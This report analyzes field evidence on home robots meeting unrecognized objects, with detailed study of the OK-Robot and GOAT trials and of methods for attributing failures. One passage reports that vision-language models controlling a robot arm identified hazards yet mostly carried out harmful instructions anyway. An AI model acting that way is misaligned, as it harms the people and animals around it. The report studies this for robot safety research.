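# How often home robots meet objects and situations they do not recognize: the field evidence

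## What it means for a robot not to recognize something in a home

A home robot is a machine that moves around a home and does physical work, such as vacuuming a floor, carrying a cup to the sink or putting toys in a box. All but the simplest floor cleaners have to identify the things around them, because the right way to treat a thing depends on what it is. Engineers prepare robots to do this by training software on pictures and recorded movements and by writing rules. Homes contain more kinds of things than any engineer has listed, so a robot will eventually meet something it has no category for. Anyone designing its safety rules will want to know how often that happens, how many of the robot's failures it causes, and how often it could hurt somebody.

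A robot uses different parts to recognize things, and each part has its own vocabulary, meaning the kinds of objects and situations it can tell apart or has rules for. An object or situation is out-of-vocabulary for a part when its kind is missing from that part's vocabulary. It is unrecognized when the robot misses it or labels it wrongly at that moment, which also happens with familiar kinds.

### A tin of balm, from camera to safety rule

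OK-Robot is a research system that fetches objects on request. It is a good example to follow step by step because *OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole process and lists every object tried, including two balms. The robot is a Stretch, which has a wheeled base, one arm and a two-fingered gripper.

Before the robot starts, a person films the room with an iPhone that records depth as well as color. A tin behind a jar, or one that covers only a few pixels, may never show up clearly. The map from this scan is not updated, so the robot also won't find a tin that somebody later carries to another room.

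Next, a program called a detector draws boxes around objects in the image. OK-Robot's detector searches for a list of text labels, which includes "container" and "object" but not "balm". If no label fits the tin well enough, the detector draws no box and the software leaves the tin out of its map. Otherwise, the software stores a vector for the tin, a list of numbers that summarizes its appearance. A model called CLIP computes these vectors. It also computes vectors for phrases, and it gives a photograph of a tin and the words "a tin" similar vectors.

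The user then names the object, CLIP turns the phrase into a vector, and the robot drives to the spot on the map whose stored vector matches best. Some spot always matches best, so if the object is missing from the map, the robot drives to a different object. In one home, the robot failed to locate a tin of Zandu brand balm when given the phrase "green zandu balm" but located it when given "green zandu balm container". The tin must have been in the map, so the error came from matching the first phrase to the stored vector. In another home, the phrase "tiger balm topical ointment" failed at the same stage.

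At the shelf, the robot takes a new picture. One model uses the shapes of the objects to propose ways to grip them, without identifying what they are. Another outlines the part of the picture that matches the user's phrase, and the robot keeps only the grips inside that outline. The software therefore has to find the tin a second time, from a new angle. Liu and colleagues built no error checks into the process, so a mistake at any step carries through to the end.

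The chain ends when the robot drops the object, and no step in it checks whether a tin of balm ought to go where the user wants it. For that, a robot needs a safety layer, a separate program that checks the actions the robot's planner proposes and blocks or changes those that would break a rule. If the rules name objects ("never put medicine where a child can reach it"), the layer can act only on things the robot has labeled with one of those names, so such rules are enough only if everything relevant to safety has a name.

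Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built such a layer for household tasks. A person writes a constraint in English, and a language model translates it into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. After an expert checks the formula, the program tracks which of the formula's basic statements are true and blocks any action that would lead to a violation. The translation can use only words already in the vocabulary. In their example about not picking up the pie before the fish is in the fridge, "fish" became "salmon" and "fridge" became "freezer". Yang and colleagues state that catching every violation in advance depends on perfect knowledge of which statements are true. In their simulated tests, the program got this information directly from the simulator.

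On a real shelf, a robot's information about an object has to come from its detector, so it matters how the robot's logic treats missing information. In the standard form of temporal logic, as *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) sets it out, every statement not marked true counts as false. If the detector has labelled a tin of medicine "container", the statement "medicine is within a child's reach" counts as false, and the robot may set the tin down on a toddler's table without triggering any safety rule. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing household agents, has the same structure. Its formulas must refer explicitly to objects and states, as in `OFF(oven)`, and each relation has a fixed set of possible target objects.

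Writing constraints in free text instead of logic does not remove the assumption. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that takes its constraint as an ordinary sentence. The filter reduced violations and partly generalized to constraints it was not trained on. But they also aimed for it to enforce only the constraints the user states, which is sensible for getting work done but offers no protection against hazards the user doesn't mention.

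Collision avoidance, by contrast, does not require names. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a navigation system that combines language rules, which have a field for the object's name, with a laser scanner that separately maps all occupied space. OK-Robot's floor map is stricter and treats unexplored floor as blocked. The robot thus treats anything unknown as an obstacle when it drives, but as harmless when it consults rules about named things. The map may keep the robot from bumping into the shelf, but it does not affect where the robot puts the balm.

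### What an open-vocabulary detector can find

Older detectors choose from a fixed list of classes set during training. An open-vocabulary detector looks for objects named in free text, so a user can add "tin of balm" without retraining it. It compares the vector of each image region with the vectors of the phrases on the current list and labels the region with the closest phrase.

The list is still finite, however, and someone has to write it. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) measured how detectors handle objects that are not on it. They ran seven open-vocabulary detectors over 4,952 photographs twice, the second time after deleting every label that applied to each photograph. Every detection in the second run was therefore a mistake, and the detectors made between 20 and 300 of them per photograph. Those counts include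 boxes with very low confidence, which a robot would discard. But with a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections from the first run, at best about one in five detections was correct across the two runs combined. In a related test on image classifiers, adding more labels lowered both accuracy and the ability to reject unknown objects.

Detectors have improved a lot since then. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues trained Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) on four million distinct phrases. On their own benchmark, it scored more than twice as high as the strongest earlier system and reached 74% of estimated human performance. It also has a component that estimates whether the named thing is in the picture, which addresses the weakness Miller and colleagues found. Miller and colleagues' error rates are therefore probably too pessimistic for a robot built in 2026. But SAM 3 still searches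 for the phrase it receives. *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (2024) describes such detectors as relying on an "oracle" for accurate prompts, and *VL-SAM-V3* (2026) likewise notes that they need category candidates at test time. One remedy is to have a second model look at the scene and propose the phrases. Carion and colleagues got good results with this approach on complex text queries, though recognition then depends partly on the second model's vocabulary.

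Another remedy is to find the object first and name it afterwards. In *Identifying the Unknown*, Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026) trained a network on pictures of a robot's empty table, so that it detects anything else on the table as an anomaly. A classifier then names the object from a dictionary of about 43,000 nouns. On a test set with 48 unusual objects, including a karabiner and an audio amplifier, the system found and correctly named up to 82.6% of the objects, compared with 14.2% for the best existing detector that works without prompts. The method needs to know what the scene looks like without unusual objects, which is easy for a laboratory table but hard for a family's kitchen shelf. In *WayPOP*, Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) inserted about 670 unfamiliar objects into real driving video and found that current methods, including open-vocabulary ones, had substantial trouble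 locating and following them.

Some robots have no separate detector and instead use a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images, and often an instruction, directly into movements. The policy's vocabulary is whatever kinds its training data contained, and no one can print it as a list. Tabbara and colleagues note that policies which learn by copying demonstrations may not learn to behave safely in risky scenes that the demonstrations lack.

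An object can easily be in one of these vocabularies but not another. OK-Robot's detector list covers the balm as a "container", but a rule about medicine won't apply to it unless something links "container" to "medicine". Similarly, a rule about sharp objects covers knitting needles in principle, but it has no effect if the detector isn't set to detect them.

### Five ways to fall outside

Researchers mostly test two of the five cases, and *HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) defines both. An unseen instance is a new example of a kind of object that was in the training data, such as a family's own cup when the robot trained on other cups. An unseen category is a kind of object that was not in the training data. In the paper's test apartment, cups, bowls and medicine bottles were familiar kinds, while a lemon, a toy drill and a Rubik's cube were new. They were new only to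 the simulated training of the robot's movement skills. The robot's detector was developed separately and trained on much broader data, so a lemon was hardly new to it. A claim that a robot coped with unseen categories therefore means little unless we know which part of the robot was not trained on them.

Robots sometimes miss or mislabel objects that their vocabulary covers. OK-Robot failed on "grey eye glass box" but succeeded on "grey eyeglass box", which differs by one space. For a drink can, a common household object, "orange soda can" failed and "metallic golden beverage can" worked. Adding categories does little to fix these errors, and a study that counts every missed object as an unknown kind will overstate how often robots meet unfamiliar kinds of object in homes.

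In the fourth case, the robot identifies an object correctly, but its safety layer has no rule for it. For example, the robot correctly labels a bottle of drain cleaner and then puts it in the low cupboard with the juice.

In the fifth case, the objects are familiar, but nobody has written a rule for the combination. An example is a pan on a lit stove with nobody in the room. The robot may have labels for the pan, the stove, the flame and people, and an engineer could write the rule in one line of temporal logic, but only after thinking of the situation. *HomeGuard* (2026), which covers context-dependent risks, gives the example of a sandwich placed next to raw chicken.

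This fifth kind of hazard can get through a gap in the rules, but it can also get through when a model is able to identify the danger and does not act on it. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened often when twelve vision-language models, including current flagships such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, controlled a robot arm. The researchers built 91 simulated scenes in which carrying out the instruction causes harm. In 34 of them the instruction is ordinary and only the image shows the danger, such as a cat in the way of a microwave door the robot is told to close. In 27 the words alone reveal the harm, and the other 30 fall in between. When asked about the risk, ten of the twelve models called more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky, but only two refused in more than 70% of the episodes when they controlled the arm.

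Learned policies did less harm in these scenes, mainly because they could rarely do the tasks. When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the policies on demonstrations free of hazards, the policies completed more of the safe tasks but also caused more harm. The researchers constructed the scenes deliberately, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such situations arise in real homes. The scenes also cover only 17 of the 57 kinds of household hazard the researchers first listed. They left out hazards that a robot arm could not cause or the simulator could not show, such as gas leaks.

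### Three rates that need not move together

The encounter rate is the number of out-of-vocabulary things a robot meets, divided by a measure of exposure such as objects handled, tasks, hours or homes. The unit matters, because a robot that meets one such thing per hundred objects may meet several per day. The choice of vocabulary also matters, because the balm is out of vocabulary for the safety rules but not for the detector. A related quantity, the missing mass, is the probability that the next object belongs to a kind not yet seen in the data.

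The failure share is the fraction of task failures caused by an unrecognized object or situation. It differs from the encounter rate because it includes familiar things that the robot mislabelled and leaves out unfamiliar things that the robot handled successfully, as it often can when the grip depends only on shape.

The share of harmful encounters is the fraction of out-of-vocabulary encounters that could cause harm. Identifying them requires judging what might have happened, because actual injuries are too rare to measure in a trial of ordinary size.

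An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Robot A tidies a playroom, and Robot B puts away kitchen and bathroom things. Each task involves one object, and "vocabulary" here means the detector's vocabulary.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects handled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Out-of-vocabulary objects | 200 | 10 |
| **Encounter rate, per 100 objects** | **20** | **1** |
| Failed tasks | 100 | 20 |
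| Failures that an unrecognized object caused | 10 | 8 |
| **Failure share** | **10%** | **40%** |
| Out-of-vocabulary encounters that could cause harm | 2 | 4 |
| **Share of harmful encounters** | **1%** | **40%** |

Robot A meets unknown objects all day, mostly odd plastic toys, and nearly always gets them into the box. Its failures come from slips and jams. Robot B meets very few unknown objects, but they include drain cleaner and loose pills. The most important figure for safety is the rate of dangerous encounters, which is the encounter rate multiplied by the share of encounters that are dangerous. Robot A has 2 dangerous encounters per 1,000 objects and Robot B has 4, although B meets unknown objects a twentieth as often.

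The share of tasks that fail does not measure how often a robot fails to recognize an object. If a user asks Robot B to put a bottle of drain cleaner in a cupboard and it chooses the juice cupboard, the log records a success, even if the robot did not recognize the bottle.

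## How to trace a failed task to an unrecognized object

A log that lists only tasks and outcomes gives neither the encounter rate nor the failure share. Getting both takes five steps:

1. Log every object the robot meets, along with every task it attempts.
2. For each failed task, record the first step that went wrong.
3. Ask whether a correct label would have changed the outcome.
4. Where possible, run the task again with the correct label or a reworded request.
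5. Report the failure share as a range, from the failures that certainly belong in it to those that might.

Each step has precedents, but none of the studies below carried out all five in a home.

### Logging objects and finding the first error

Frijns, Hirschmanner and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task...*, checked every object. They asked 31 museum visitors in Vienna to arrange six workshop items, such as wood glue and a measuring tape, on shelves in front of a Pepper robot, which then scanned the shelves. The robot missed 63 of the 726 visible objects (9%), but 58 of the 122 scans (48%) contained at least one error, mainly because the robot could miss any of six objects in each scan. The detector had trained on all six kinds of object, so these errors don't show how it handles unknown kinds, but they do show that the error rate per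 task can be much higher than the rate per object.

For each object, the log needs to include the name a person would give it, the label the robot gave it, and what the robot did with it. It also needs to include whether that kind of object was in the detector's vocabulary and whether it was in the safety rules' vocabulary. An observer has to name the objects, because the robot cannot list the ones it missed.

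The next step is to find the error that made each task fail. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents carry out laboratory experiments, uses the "first decisive error", meaning the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. Suppose a robot takes a garlic press for a stapler, carries it to the desk and runs out of time there. The decisive error is the wrong label, even though the run ended at the time limit. It is easy to confuse how a run ended with why it failed. In 79% of the 231 failed episodes that *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) analyzed, the agent stopped before its simulation budget ran out, for example because it gave up or wrongly declared success.

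The causes of many failures will stay vague. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI coding agents on simulated robots and had other AI agents label the failures. The labellers could name a root cause only if the video or log supported it, and in 47% of the failures the most specific cause they gave was "control".

Failures are easier to trace in a robot built from separate modules. *TiPToP* (2026) traced 55 failures in 173 trials to particular modules: 31 to grasping, 13 to reconstructing the scene's shapes, 6 to detection and 5 to planning. But an unfamiliar object can also cause a failure that is recorded under a module other than detection. Some of the grasping failures occurred when the grasp model proposed no grip and the software fell back on a simpler rule. The detector may have recognized those objects even though they were unfamiliar to the grasp model.

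### Running the task again

The first error in a failed task is not necessarily the cause that matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label read off a finished log cannot separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They write about software agents, but the same problem applies to home robots. When a robot fails with an unfamiliar object in a cluttered drawer, the clutter may have caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose restoring the state before the error, changing one thing and continuing, with a control run in which nothing changes.

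Wang and colleagues' results show why the control is needed. On 391 simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 28% when it had only the robot's sensors and in 45% when it could also look up the exact state of every object. Perception may not explain the whole difference, because some failed runs also succeeded in a control that added no information and only hid the signal that reports success. At steps that needed little precision, 34% of 97 earlier failures succeeded with the exact state and 14% succeeded in the control. At steps that needed a tight fit or an exact position, the figures were 21% and 19% of 91 failures, so the exact state hardly helped. The exact state also includes positions, so even the gain over the control overstates what correct labels alone would do.

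Correct labels are easy to supply in a simulator. HomeRobot's baselines succeeded at most 0.8% of the time without them and at most 11.6% with them, according to the *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report (Team KuzHum)* (2024). In a real home, a person has to put the object back, outline it in the camera image and type its name. The robot should then try the task several times with the label and several times without it. If the software does not accept manual labels, rewording the request is a partial substitute.

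### Twenty failures, worked through

In this invented log, a robot that fetches objects failed 20 tasks in one home. "List" means the detector's list of labels. The last two columns show how many failures count toward each bound.

| Failures | What happened | Rerun | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correct label, but the object slipped from the gripper | Not needed | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Correct label, but the arm could not reach | Not needed | 0 | 0 |
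| 1 | The robot hit a chair and the operator stopped the run | Not done | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A drinking glass with the correct label gave no depth reading | Fails with the label confirmed | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Kind not on the list, such as a garlic press | Succeeds with the correct label | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Kind on the list but wrong label, such as a mug taken for a bowl | Succeeds with the correct label | 2 | 2 |
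| 1 | The user asked for "the clicker", which the robot had labelled "remote control" | Succeeds when reworded | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Kind not on the list | Fails with the correct label because the grip slips | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Kind not on the list | Impossible, because the object is gone | 0 | 2 |
| **20** | | | **5** | **10** |

The failure share is therefore between 25% and 50%. If we count only kinds of object that were not on the list, it is between 15% and 35% (3 to 7 failures).

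The drinking glass failure is hard to classify because the robot recognizes the glass but cannot locate its surface. Depth cameras often fail on clear materials, and Liu and colleagues saw the same problem with a transparent object. A correct label would not prevent the failure, so it is excluded from both bounds. Wang and colleagues would classify it as a "perception" failure, a category that covers errors in estimating an object's position as well as its identity. If a rerun supplied the exact state of every object, the task would succeed, and a careless analyst would then attribute the original failure to recognition. The rerun should therefore supply the correct label and leave the depth data unchanged.

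In the clicker case, the detector worked, but the part that matches requests to labels failed. This case belongs in the upper bound because only some readers will count a failed match as a failure to recognize the object.

The two objects that slipped even with a correct label had two problems each. *EmbodiedLab*'s rule attributes a failure to the earlier cause if it was enough to make the run fail, which here is the missing label. But the rerun suggests that the task would have failed even with a correct label. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases. *Sufficient component cause simulations* describes a framework in which the first complete set of causes is responsible for the outcome, although a second complete set may also be present. I would not try to settle such cases one by one, so the log needs an upper bound.

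### A cabinet mistaken for a bag

Naming mismatches also occur in working systems. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When the robot can't do something, the user can ask why, and a language model looks for the answer in the robot's database of objects and its record of the scene. The database listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, `ikea_bagganas`. The language model did not always identify this as a cabinet and sometimes took it for an "ikea bag".

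The researchers then gave the model a dictionary of uncommon terms, and the accuracy of its explanations about unmet conditions rose from 78.8% to 92.4%. The test covered only 11 situations, which the model answered three times each, and it measured explanations, not completed tasks. But it shows why the log should record naming mismatches separately. A dictionary entry helped in this case, whereas more training pictures of cabinets would not have, because the cabinet was already in the database.

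### Published taxonomies rarely separate unknown objects

Most published lists of failure types would not distinguish an unfamiliar object, such as the garlic press, from a familiar one with the wrong label, such as the mug. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reviewed the main earlier taxonomies and combined them into one that divides failures into technical and interaction failures. Its closest entry to unfamiliar objects is "uncertainties in the interaction with the environment".

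Newer taxonomies for robot arms are more specific about movements than about recognition. *AHA* (2024) lists seven failure modes, including acting on the wrong object, and *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) lists ten, including confusing objects. Neither records whether the robot had ever learned that kind of object. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) records a perception failure whenever the software cannot find its target, whether the target is unknown, hidden or badly described. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) divides 81 failures among planning, navigation and manipulation and has no perception category.

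The scheme from Besch and colleagues comes closest to what the log should record. It sorts disagreements between user and robot into five types. In one, the object is missing from the robot's database; in another, the object is in the database but the robot does not currently see it. In their demonstration, the unknown objects were a toy pineapple and a toy octopus. The distinction matters in practice because a user can help the robot find a familiar mug, but adding a new kind of object often takes an expert. The scheme explains single incidents, and Besch and colleagues did not use it to count failures. However, any existing taxonomy could adopt the distinction by adding two columns, one for whether the kind of object was in the vocabulary and one for whether the label was right.

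### How trial design hides encounters

Even a careful log covers only the objects and requests included in the trial. Liu and colleagues used objects they found in each home, which is better than bringing their own, but they picked ones that fit the gripper. This may have excluded objects such as a frying pan or a bag of loose pills. They also had a vision-language model write the requests, to keep the wording consistent and free of experimenter bias. This makes sense for comparing homes but leaves out the words residents would use. Before the picking runs, they set aside objects that the robot's map could not locate, so they did not test whether the robot could grip them.

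Other teams supply the objects themselves. In the real-world stage of the competition described in *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), the organizers chose and placed a plastic cup, a toy animal and a toy lemon. Frijns and colleagues trained their detector on 11 objects and used the six it detected most reliably. Such trials can be useful for comparing systems, but the teams running them determine how often a robot meets an object it does not recognize.

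Recording training data in the test home has a similar effect. If a team films demonstrations in a kitchen and then tests the robot there, the family's unusual garlic press is already in the training data when the count begins. The trial then measures how the robot performs in a home it was trained on, so the log should list the objects that appeared in the recordings.

Stopping a run early hides the causes of failure at later steps. In the competition, the organizers halted a run after three collisions, so a robot that kept bumping into furniture on its way to the toy lemon was never tested on recognizing or gripping it. Evaluators can instead record the collision, move the robot to where it should have been and let it continue. They can also divide the failures at each step by the number of runs that reached that step, as Wang and colleagues do, rather than by all runs.

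Users can also raise the error count by testing the robot. The visitors in Vienna did this increasingly often, hiding an object behind another in none of the first interactions, four of the second and five of the third. Eleven visitors saw at least one detection error in the first round, 11 in the second and 17 in the third. Curious residents might also test a new robot in its first week, so early counts could overstate the long-run error rate.

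### Why fixing recognition recovers less than its share

If a task has three steps, recognizing, gripping and placing, and each works 80% of the time independently of the others, the whole task succeeds in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51% of attempts. Out of 100 tasks, 20 fail at recognition, 16 at gripping and about 13 at placing. In a log that records only the first error, recognition accounts for 20 of the 49 failures, or 41%.

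If recognition were perfect, success would rise to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. That is a gain of 13 tasks instead of 20, because 7 of the tasks that no longer fail at recognition would fail at gripping or placing. Recognition accounts for 41% of the recorded failures, but perfecting it would reduce failures by only 26%. Perfect placing would also gain 13 tasks. The log records far more failures at recognition than at placing only because recognition comes first. In real homes the gain from perfect recognition could be even smaller, since an object that is hard to recognize may also be hard to grip.

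*BINDER* (2025) gives real counts for such a chain. In 120 trials, the robot reached the target area 114 times, gripped the object in 102 of those runs and placed it in 94 of those 102, for an overall success rate of 78%. In 3 of the 26 failures, the robot reached the area but did not detect the object, so perfect detection at that point would have prevented at most three failures.

The shares of failures attributed to different causes can also add up to more than 100%, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes for the causes of disease. Suppose a robot mistakes a heavy glass jar for a plastic one, grips it lightly and drops it. Either a correct label or a firmer default grip would have prevented the drop, so the whole failure can be attributed to both the wrong label and the light grip. The failure share can therefore overlap with the shares for other causes.

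### What small trials can show

The bounds from the worked log cover doubt about causes. They do not cover chance, which matters a great deal in small trials. For $k$ events in $n$ independent trials, with $\hat{p} = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot experiments, runs between

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

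The winning team in the competition succeeded in 1 of 3 real-world runs. The formula gives an interval from 6% to 79%, so the team's true success rate could be low or high. The organizers' baseline, trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 2 of 3 runs after scoring 0% in the simulated stage. OK-Robot succeeded in 100 of 171 trials (58.5%), with a much narrower interval of 51% to 66%. Liu and colleagues describe the OK-Robot result as nearly 1.8 times the performance of prior work. That matches 58.5% divided by the winning team's 33.3%, so the figure for prior work appears to come from only three runs.

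For the invented log, the formula gives 11% to 47% for the lower bound of 5 in 20, and 30% to 70% for the upper bound of 10 in 20. Allowing for both kinds of doubt, the failure share could be anywhere from 11% to 70%. The share would still be uncertain if the log contained no such cases. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%. By the same arithmetic, a log of 20 failures with none traced to an unrecognized object is compatible with a failure share of almost 17%.

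These intervals assume independent trials, but trials in the same home share a floor plan, a robot and often the objects. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) therefore advises counting objects instead of trials when the claim is about unseen objects. Twenty attempts at one garlic press help measure how well the robot handles that press, but they count as little more than one attempt when estimating the failure share across homes.

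## Fetching named objects in ten homes: OK-Robot and its successors

Liu and colleagues tested OK-Robot in ten New York homes, recording 171 attempts to pick up an object and drop it somewhere else. Their paper breaks down the failures in detail, and its appendix lists every attempt and the step where each failed attempt went wrong. Readers can use this list to check the published percentages and to work out what the paper doesn't report, such as whether attempts failed more often when the object was missing from the detector's list.

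### From a phone scan to a dropped object

Scanning a room with a phone takes less than a minute, and the software turns the scan into a map in less than five more. The OWL-ViT detector searches each frame for objects that match just over 200 labels from ScanNet200, a set of labels for scans of indoor spaces. Some labels are narrow ("fish oil", "ping pong ball") and a few are catch-alls ("object", "container"). The software divides the room into 5-centimeter cubes and gives each cube that holds part of a detected object a CLIP vector, averaged over the detections there and weighted by their confidence.

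The robot drives to the cube that best matches the request, which can include a landmark. For a red bottle on a white rack, the software finds the ten cubes that best match the bottle and the fifty that best match the rack, then picks the bottle cube closest to a rack cube. At the object, a model called AnyGrasp generates possible grips, and the software ranks horizontal ones higher because small calibration errors affect them less. The robot finds the drop location with the same kind of lookup, outlines it in a new picture and opens the gripper about 20 centimeters above it.

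The protocol called for 10 to 20 objects that fit the gripper in each scene, and the appendix lists 16 to 19 per home. OpenAI's GPT-4V worded the requests. Objects that the robot could not locate using the map count as navigation failures. The robot attempted the others one after another, and nobody reset the room between attempts.

### What tidying changed

OK-Robot completed 58.5% of attempts in the rooms as found. The researchers then cleaned up each room twice, repeating the trials after each cleanup. Each time, they kept only objects that had caused no ambiguity, cleared the clutter around them and generally moved them to places easier to reach. Navigation errors fell from 15% to 12% and then 4%, and manipulation errors from 25% to 16% and then 13%. After the second cleanup, the robot succeeded in 82.4% of attempts.

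The appendix suggests that most of the 24-point gain came from leaving out difficult objects. About 88 objects remained in the last round, and the robot had already fetched about 76% of them in the untidied rooms. That leaves only about 6 points for tidying and better placement. Navigation errors show the same pattern, since the error rate for the remaining objects was already about 6% before any tidying. This split is rough, because the researchers may have kept some objects that the robot had fetched by luck, which would make tidying look less useful than it was. Even so, the 82.4% success rate doesn't describe what to expect in a home where the family might also ask for the difficult objects.

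Results also varied widely between homes. With the homes left as found, the robot succeeded with 14 of 17 objects in one and 5 of 17 in another, and the map failed to locate between zero and four objects per home.

### The share of failures that began with a failed lookup

Liu and colleagues name three leading causes of failure: the map returned the wrong object (9.3% of trials), the grasping model proposed a difficult pose (8.0%), and the hardware had problems (7.5%). These are percentages of all trials at all three clean-up levels, so they can't be compared directly with the 41.5% failure rate in rooms left as found, which was higher than in tidied rooms. The appendix reports about 376 trials and 120 failures across the three levels. Wrong lookups account for about 35 of those failures, or 29%.

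For the rooms as found, the matching figures are the 15% of attempts that failed at navigation and the 41.5% that failed overall, which give a share of 36%. The appendix confirms the denominator. The 171 attempts are the as-found level alone, and 26 of them failed at navigation, 42 at manipulation and 2 at placing, so navigation accounts for 26 of 70 failures, or 37%. (The listed successes come to 101, one more than the published 58.5% implies.)

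This share is the most that unfamiliar kinds of object could have caused in the logged trials, since it also includes ambiguous requests, look-alike objects and familiar things that the map missed. Liu and colleagues write that lookups generally failed in scenes with several similar objects. A few manipulation failures could in principle also have come from unrecognized objects, because the software has to outline the object again at the shelf. But those that the paper describes came from poor grips, collisions, limited reach, and flat or transparent objects.

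When the map located the object, the robot completed 101 of 145 attempts, or 70%. If the 26 lost objects were no harder to grip and place than the others, perfect lookups would have added about 18 successes. That would have removed 26% of the failures, which is less than the 37% caused by failed lookups, because the robot would still have failed to grip or place some of the objects it found.

### Objects that the list left out

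About 60 of the 171 as-found requests were for objects with no specific label on the detector's list, such as a wallet, a playing card or steel wool. The encounter rate for this vocabulary is therefore high, at roughly 35 per 100 objects. But the map failed to locate about 15% of objects whether or not they had a specific label (9 of these 60 and 17 of the other 110 or so).

Sorting the requests takes some judgment (socks could count as "clothes", which is on the list). Nine failures in 60 are also compatible with a true failure rate from 8% to 26%, so a modest disadvantage for unlisted objects could have gone unnoticed, though a severe one would probably have shown up.

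The list matters so little because the detector can draw a box around a wallet under a catch-all label such as "object", and CLIP then matches the request to the picture. The map also failed to locate a multivitamin container, a hand sanitizer, a black hat and a power adapter, even though the list has labels for all four. Gaps in the list can explain at most 9 of the 70 failures, or 13%, and probably fewer, since listed objects failed just as often.

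### Six requests that worked after rewording

The paper shows six failed requests and, for each, a rewording that located the object. The appendix gives the result of each reworded request.

| Failed request | Reworded request | Result in the room as found |
|---|---|---|
| Orange soda can | Metallic golden beverage can | Success |
| Grey eye glass box | Grey eyeglass box | Failed at gripping |
| Green zandu balm | Green zandu balm container | Success |
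| McDonalds french fries container | Fast-food french fries container | Failed at dropping |
| Brown bandage roll | Brown medical bandage | Success |
| Red insecticide | Red spray on brown shelf | Success |

All six fit the third of the five cases, in which the robot misses something its vocabulary covers. Like the balm, each object was in the map, and the robot failed only in matching it to the request.

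All six objects were unseen instances, since no part of the robot had been trained on these families' belongings. It is harder to say whether any of them belonged to an unseen category. The detector's list has no separate labels for balm, bandages or insecticide, but CLIP may well have been trained on pictures of all three.

The rewordings also lower navigation's share of the failures. The appendix lists the six requests that worked but not the six that failed. If a resident had used the failed wordings and given up, there would have been 32 navigation failures among 74 failures, or 43% instead of 37%. The 37% is therefore an upper bound only for the requests as logged. Liu and colleagues suggest having the robot confirm with the user which object it has found, which would catch many of these errors before it drives off.

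The insecticide is the most important of the six for safety. The wording that worked no longer contains the word "insecticide", so a rule that checked the request for poisons would not have applied. The robot put the can on a kitchen countertop, and the log records a success. This is the fourth case, because OK-Robot has no safety rules. Other successes include medicine left on a chair in two homes and detergent dropped at a microwave. The researchers needed destinations for a test, so these examples aren't evidence of how often a family would ask for such a thing. But anyone looking for dangerous encounters would have to search the successes as well as the failures.

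### GOAT: familiar objects in nine rented homes

A few months before OK-Robot, *GOAT* (Chang, Gervet and colleagues, 2023) tested navigation to objects on a larger scale. A four-legged Spot robot searched nine rented homes it had not seen before and reached 83% of 675 goals. It succeeded 94% of the time when given a category, such as "sink", 86% when given a photograph of a particular object, and 68% when given a description, such as a bed with black and white stripes.

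All the goals came from 15 categories, including chairs, beds, cups and bottles, and the detector had trained on all of them, so the robot was never sent to find an unknown kind of object. The drop from 94% to 68% must have another cause, most likely that the robot struggled to tell apart objects of the same category, such as two beds. In an offline test on hand-labelled routes through the same homes, CLIP matched only 73% of the descriptions to the right object, even when it chose among objects of the right category. A different method, which matched photographs instead of descriptions, was right 95% of the time.

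The team had also tried open-vocabulary detectors and found them significantly worse than a fixed-list detector from 2017. They suggest that making the newer models more versatile also made them somewhat less reliable, or that their web training data contained too few scenes like those a robot sees. Detectors have since improved, so this ranking probably no longer holds. But a designer may still have to choose between a detector that reliably finds common objects like cups and one that can also look for less common ones like a garlic press.

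*GOAT* also suggests that short trials underestimate how well a robot performs when it stays in one home. The robot's success rate rose from 60% for the first goal in a home to 90% from the fifth goal on, because by then it had explored the rooms and stored pictures of what it had seen.

### Robots that can answer "not found"

OK-Robot's lookup always returns a best match, even when the object is absent, and other systems share this weakness. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) found that when an object was absent, searches based on text or image similarity correctly reported this at most 9% of the time. The paper's own system adds a step that checks the retrieved picture for the object. It was at least as reliable as running a detector over every stored picture and needed about a tenth as many detector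 runs. Without such a check, a robot sent for missing cough syrup may bring a different bottle instead of asking where the syrup is.

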